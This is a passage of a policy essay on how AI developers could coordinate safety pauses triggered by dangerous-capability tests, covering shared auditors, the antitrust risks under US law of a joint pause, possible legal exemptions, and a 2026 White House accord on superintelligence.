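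In this scheme, a test result triggers each pause, and even the first pause could be large, whereas an iterated trust kickstarter starts small and grows. Developers stop only when there is evidence of danger, so a sceptical company has less reason to object than it would to a pause on a fixed date.

The third stage is the hardest because a developer has to stop even though its own model passed. Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance of failing a test in any quarter. Each would have to pause for its own failures in 10% of quarters, but at least one of the four would fail in about 34%, so most of the time each developer lost would be due to its competitors' failures.

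A developer that gives notice of a dangerous capability also tells its rivals that its model can do something theirs may not be able to do. It could avoid both the pause and the disclosure by testing less thoroughly. The developers therefore need common tests, run by someone other than the developer being tested.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or hire the same auditor and promise it they will pause when a model fails. A government could also require them to pause by law. METR now works inside two rivals, which is a first step towards a shared auditor. But its published role is to investigate and report, and a report that alarms OpenAI doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

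### Would a joint pause break antitrust law?

American law makes some of these versions risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements between competitors to produce less, without asking whether they did any harm. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

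A pause is an agreement among AI developers to produce less, or at least later. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting that they had. The carmakers' delay would have harmed the public, while AI developers would be trying to protect the public. But both would be agreements between competitors not to outdo each other in research.

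Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would put lives at risk. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI developers who defend a pause by saying that competition makes them careless would be making a similar argument.

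Developers could instead defend a joint pause as a safety standard. Courts have accepted industry safety standards that make products better or easier to compare, especially if the process is open and no company can use it to shut out a competitor. A brief, published pause to fix a specific danger might qualify, but a general slowdown among the market leaders would be harder to defend. No close precedent involves a threat as large as the one AI developers describe, so their lawyers can't be confident of either outcome.

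Antitrust penalties are large enough to make developers cautious. A company can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and an executive up to ten years in prison, though prosecutors usually save criminal charges for secret cartels. Anyone who proves that an agreement harmed their business can recover three times their loss.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company sets and follows its own policy | Low | There is no agreement |
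| Companies share incident reports and safety test results | Fairly low | Sharing can make products safer without limiting output |
| Each company promises a shared auditor that it will pause | Moderate to high | A court may treat separate contracts as one agreement |
| Companies sign an assurance contract to pause | High | They openly agree to limit output |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | The companies are obeying the government |

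An assurance contract is attractive because it takes effect only when every rival signs, but that condition also creates antitrust risk. Judges look for conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone, because it suggests an agreement. A company that signs such a contract is stating in writing that it wouldn't act alone.

Leaving commitments unsigned doesn't remove the legal risk. A court can infer an agreement from signals and matching behaviour, and even a signal that nobody answers can lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons. On a call with investors, its chief executive had described a plan to raise prices and had made clear that the price war would resume if its only rival kept pursuing its customers. This was a public, conditional commitment backed by a threat of retaliation. A regulator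 might well treat an offer to pause for safety differently from one about prices, but a cautious lawyer would notice the similarity.

Companies face much less legal risk when they ask for a law. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1961, the right to petition the government has protected competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would restrict competition. This protection covers a joint request for a mandatory pause and would also cover one for Amodei's proposals of 30 November, which would let regulators block training or deployment, require embedded evaluators and control the pace of development.

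### Ways to make cooperation legal

The smallest change would be clearer guidance. In *Charting a Path to AI Accountability* (2023), Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allows. In December 2024, the US antitrust agencies instead withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Developers can still describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favourable reply would reassure them about federal prosecutors, but customers and states could still sue.

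Congress could go further and write an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI could protect the sharing of incident notices and test results, which are the easiest first steps. It would protect agreements to pause only if Congress explicitly included them.

AI developers may already be able to coordinate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The president would first have to decide that the danger from AI threatened national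 defence.

Three market leaders could misuse any exemption by calling a delay a safety measure while they went on selling their existing models at a high price, or by setting a safety threshold that only they could afford to meet. Limiting the exemption to published, fixed-term agreements that are open to smaller companies would reduce that danger. The exemption should also ban discussion of prices and customers. These conditions would suit a trust-building scheme anyway, since it needs written terms, short steps and a way for new rivals to join.

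### What the White House accord adds

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after the pledge but before the first evaluators were embedded. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The commitment mainly adds companies that took no part in the exchange between Amodei and Altman. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. On either description, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have promised some outside scrutiny, but not employee-like access. A short review by an auditor that needed the company's permission to publish might be enough to meet the commitment.

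The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to abandon Altman's stronger pledge. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord but, as thezvi noted, didn't mention the pledge. A company with two overlapping commitments can choose to be judged by the easier one. Signing the accord should have raised the minimum for everybody, but instead it gave OpenAI a lower standard that it could plausibly say it had met.

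A White House ceremony also does not protect the signatories from antitrust law if they later agree to pause together. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, and held that they would have had no immunity even if federal officials had known about the scheme or tacitly approved it. The six companies can hire auditors without this risk, but to slow down together they would need a new law from Congress or a formal agreement under an existing one.
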